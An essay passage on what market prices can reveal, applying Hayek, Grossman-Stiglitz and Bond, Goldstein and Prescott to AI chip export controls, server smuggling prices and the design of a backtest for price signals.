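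The case for learning from prices goes back to Hayek, who argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people and that no central authority could collect them. In his example, the price of tin rises because someone finds a new use for it or a mine closes, and users all over the world economise without knowing what happened. Hayek considered it "very significant that it does not matter" which of the two made tin scarce.

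Tin users can respond to a higher price without knowing why tin has become scarce. That is a strong argument for letting prices coordinate an economy, but it is awkward for an analyst who wants to know the cause.

Asset prices can still forecast well. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites Richard Roll's well-known finding that orange juice futures predicted the weather better than the US National Weather Service.

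Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that market prices cannot reveal all information if information is costly. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of an asset's future return, while the rest remains unknowable. Traders who buy this information trade on it, which moves the price, and the others try to infer it from the price. If the price revealed all of it, nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal none of it, and one trader could profit by paying. The market can therefore settle only where the price reveals part of the information, so that those who paid for it earn enough to cover the cost.

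The model gives a formula for how much the price reveals. Let R² be the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part of the return:

R² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a is traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by that of the unknowable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, R² is 0.89. If the information costs four times as much, R² falls to 0.51, and once ac passes about 0.35, nobody buys it and the price carries no information. More random trading does not change R² as long as some traders buy the information and others do not, because it makes the information more profitable, which attracts just enough informed traders to offset the noise.

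Hyperscalers publish their spending plans, so worldwide demand for chips is easy to learn about, and chip shares probably reflect it well. A smuggling route or an unannounced halt in licences is much harder to discover, and insiders who know about it may break the law by trading on it. That legal risk was smaller for people who bought Lithium Corporation shares in 1953. Share prices should therefore reflect a secret restriction less well than the AI boom. The price of a smuggled server depends less on difficult research, because a broker whose supplier has run out learns this through ordinary business and raises the price.

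### When officials act on prices

A price can also become harder to interpret because officials act on it. Suppose American officials tighten enforcement whenever cheap servers in China suggest that smuggling is going well. Without a crackdown, a server might sell for $1 million when supply is moderate and $600,000 when it is plentiful. But if traders expect plentiful supply to provoke a crackdown, they will pay more for servers already in the country, perhaps $1 million as well. Officials who see a price of $1 million then cannot tell whether supply is moderate, or plentiful and about to be cut off.

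Bond and colleagues analyse this problem using a company's board. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that the chief executive is bad and investors expect the board to find a replacement. The price is ambiguous even though traders in the model know the company's true condition. The ambiguity disappears if the intervention that investors expect pushes the price further in the direction it was already moving, as when a regulator forces a weak bank to sell its assets cheaply.

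How much officials can learn from a price depends on how precise their own information is. If it is fairly precise, they can work out how much of the price reflects the underlying facts and how much reflects the action traders expect them to take. If it is moderately precise, they may misread the market and intervene too often or too rarely. If it is poor, they cannot learn what they need from the price. Prices are therefore unlikely to replace inspections or customs intelligence, because officials need that intelligence to interpret the price.

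As remedies, Bond and colleagues suggest that officials follow more than one security, publish what they know, or set up a prediction market on their own decision. For chip controls, such a market might trade a contract that pays $1 if BIS tightens enforcement within three months. If the contract is cheap and servers are expensive, the high server price probably reflects present scarcity. If both are expensive, traders may be pricing in a crackdown.

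Acting on prices can also make them less informative by discouraging informed trading. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009), a preliminary paper, shows that government intervention based on prices may weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. For example, a trader who bets on a shortage loses money if the rising price prompts the government to release more supply. A price that guides policy is also worth manipulating, as is an index used to settle futures contracts.

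### Designing a backtest

The likelihood ratios in the examples so far are invented. A backtest could estimate real ones by applying a fixed rule to past data, as if the analyst did not know what happened next. For chip restrictions, it might work as follows:

1. List the events from official documents and company filings, without looking at prices. Record separately when the supply of chips changed and when the public found out.
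2. Choose one price series and one threshold, such as a rise of more than 10% in a month in the ratio of Chinese to American server prices.
3. Write down the rival causes and what would count as evidence of each, such as a jump in Chinese token use or a fall in the renminbi.
4. Set the rule using earlier years, publish it, and test it on later ones.
5. Use only figures that were available at the time, because research firms revise their estimates and news reports often give a price weeks later.
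6. Count the alarms in months with and without an event, and report both.

Suppose that 60 test months include 6 in which controls tightened, and that the rule raises an alarm in 4 of those and in 5 of the other 54. The likelihood ratio is 67% divided by 9%, or about 7. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 20. If the probability of tightening were 5% before an alarm, the alarm would raise it to between 12% and 51%. Separating American restrictions from Chinese ones would leave even fewer events in each group.

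Existing studies use parts of this design. Taboga's comparison of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 lists the rival causes but does not fix its dates in advance. The New York Fed study of American suppliers avoids that problem by applying the same window to all 250 events. But it measures average losses after known restrictions, so it cannot show how often similar losses occur without a restriction. Cohn and colleagues compare event days with ordinary periods, but not for chip controls.

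To backtest price signals for the build-out, an analyst could use GPU rents, memory prices and capacity prices to forecast how much computing power companies will add in the next two quarters, then compare the forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. The analyst should also check whether the forecasts are more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that computing power keeps growing 2.3-fold a year. If they are not, prices add nothing to a forecast of growth, however closely they seem to follow the boom in hindsight. The test would cover a short period, because most GPU rental indices are only a few years old. Errors in the satellite estimates would also make even a good forecast look worse than it is.
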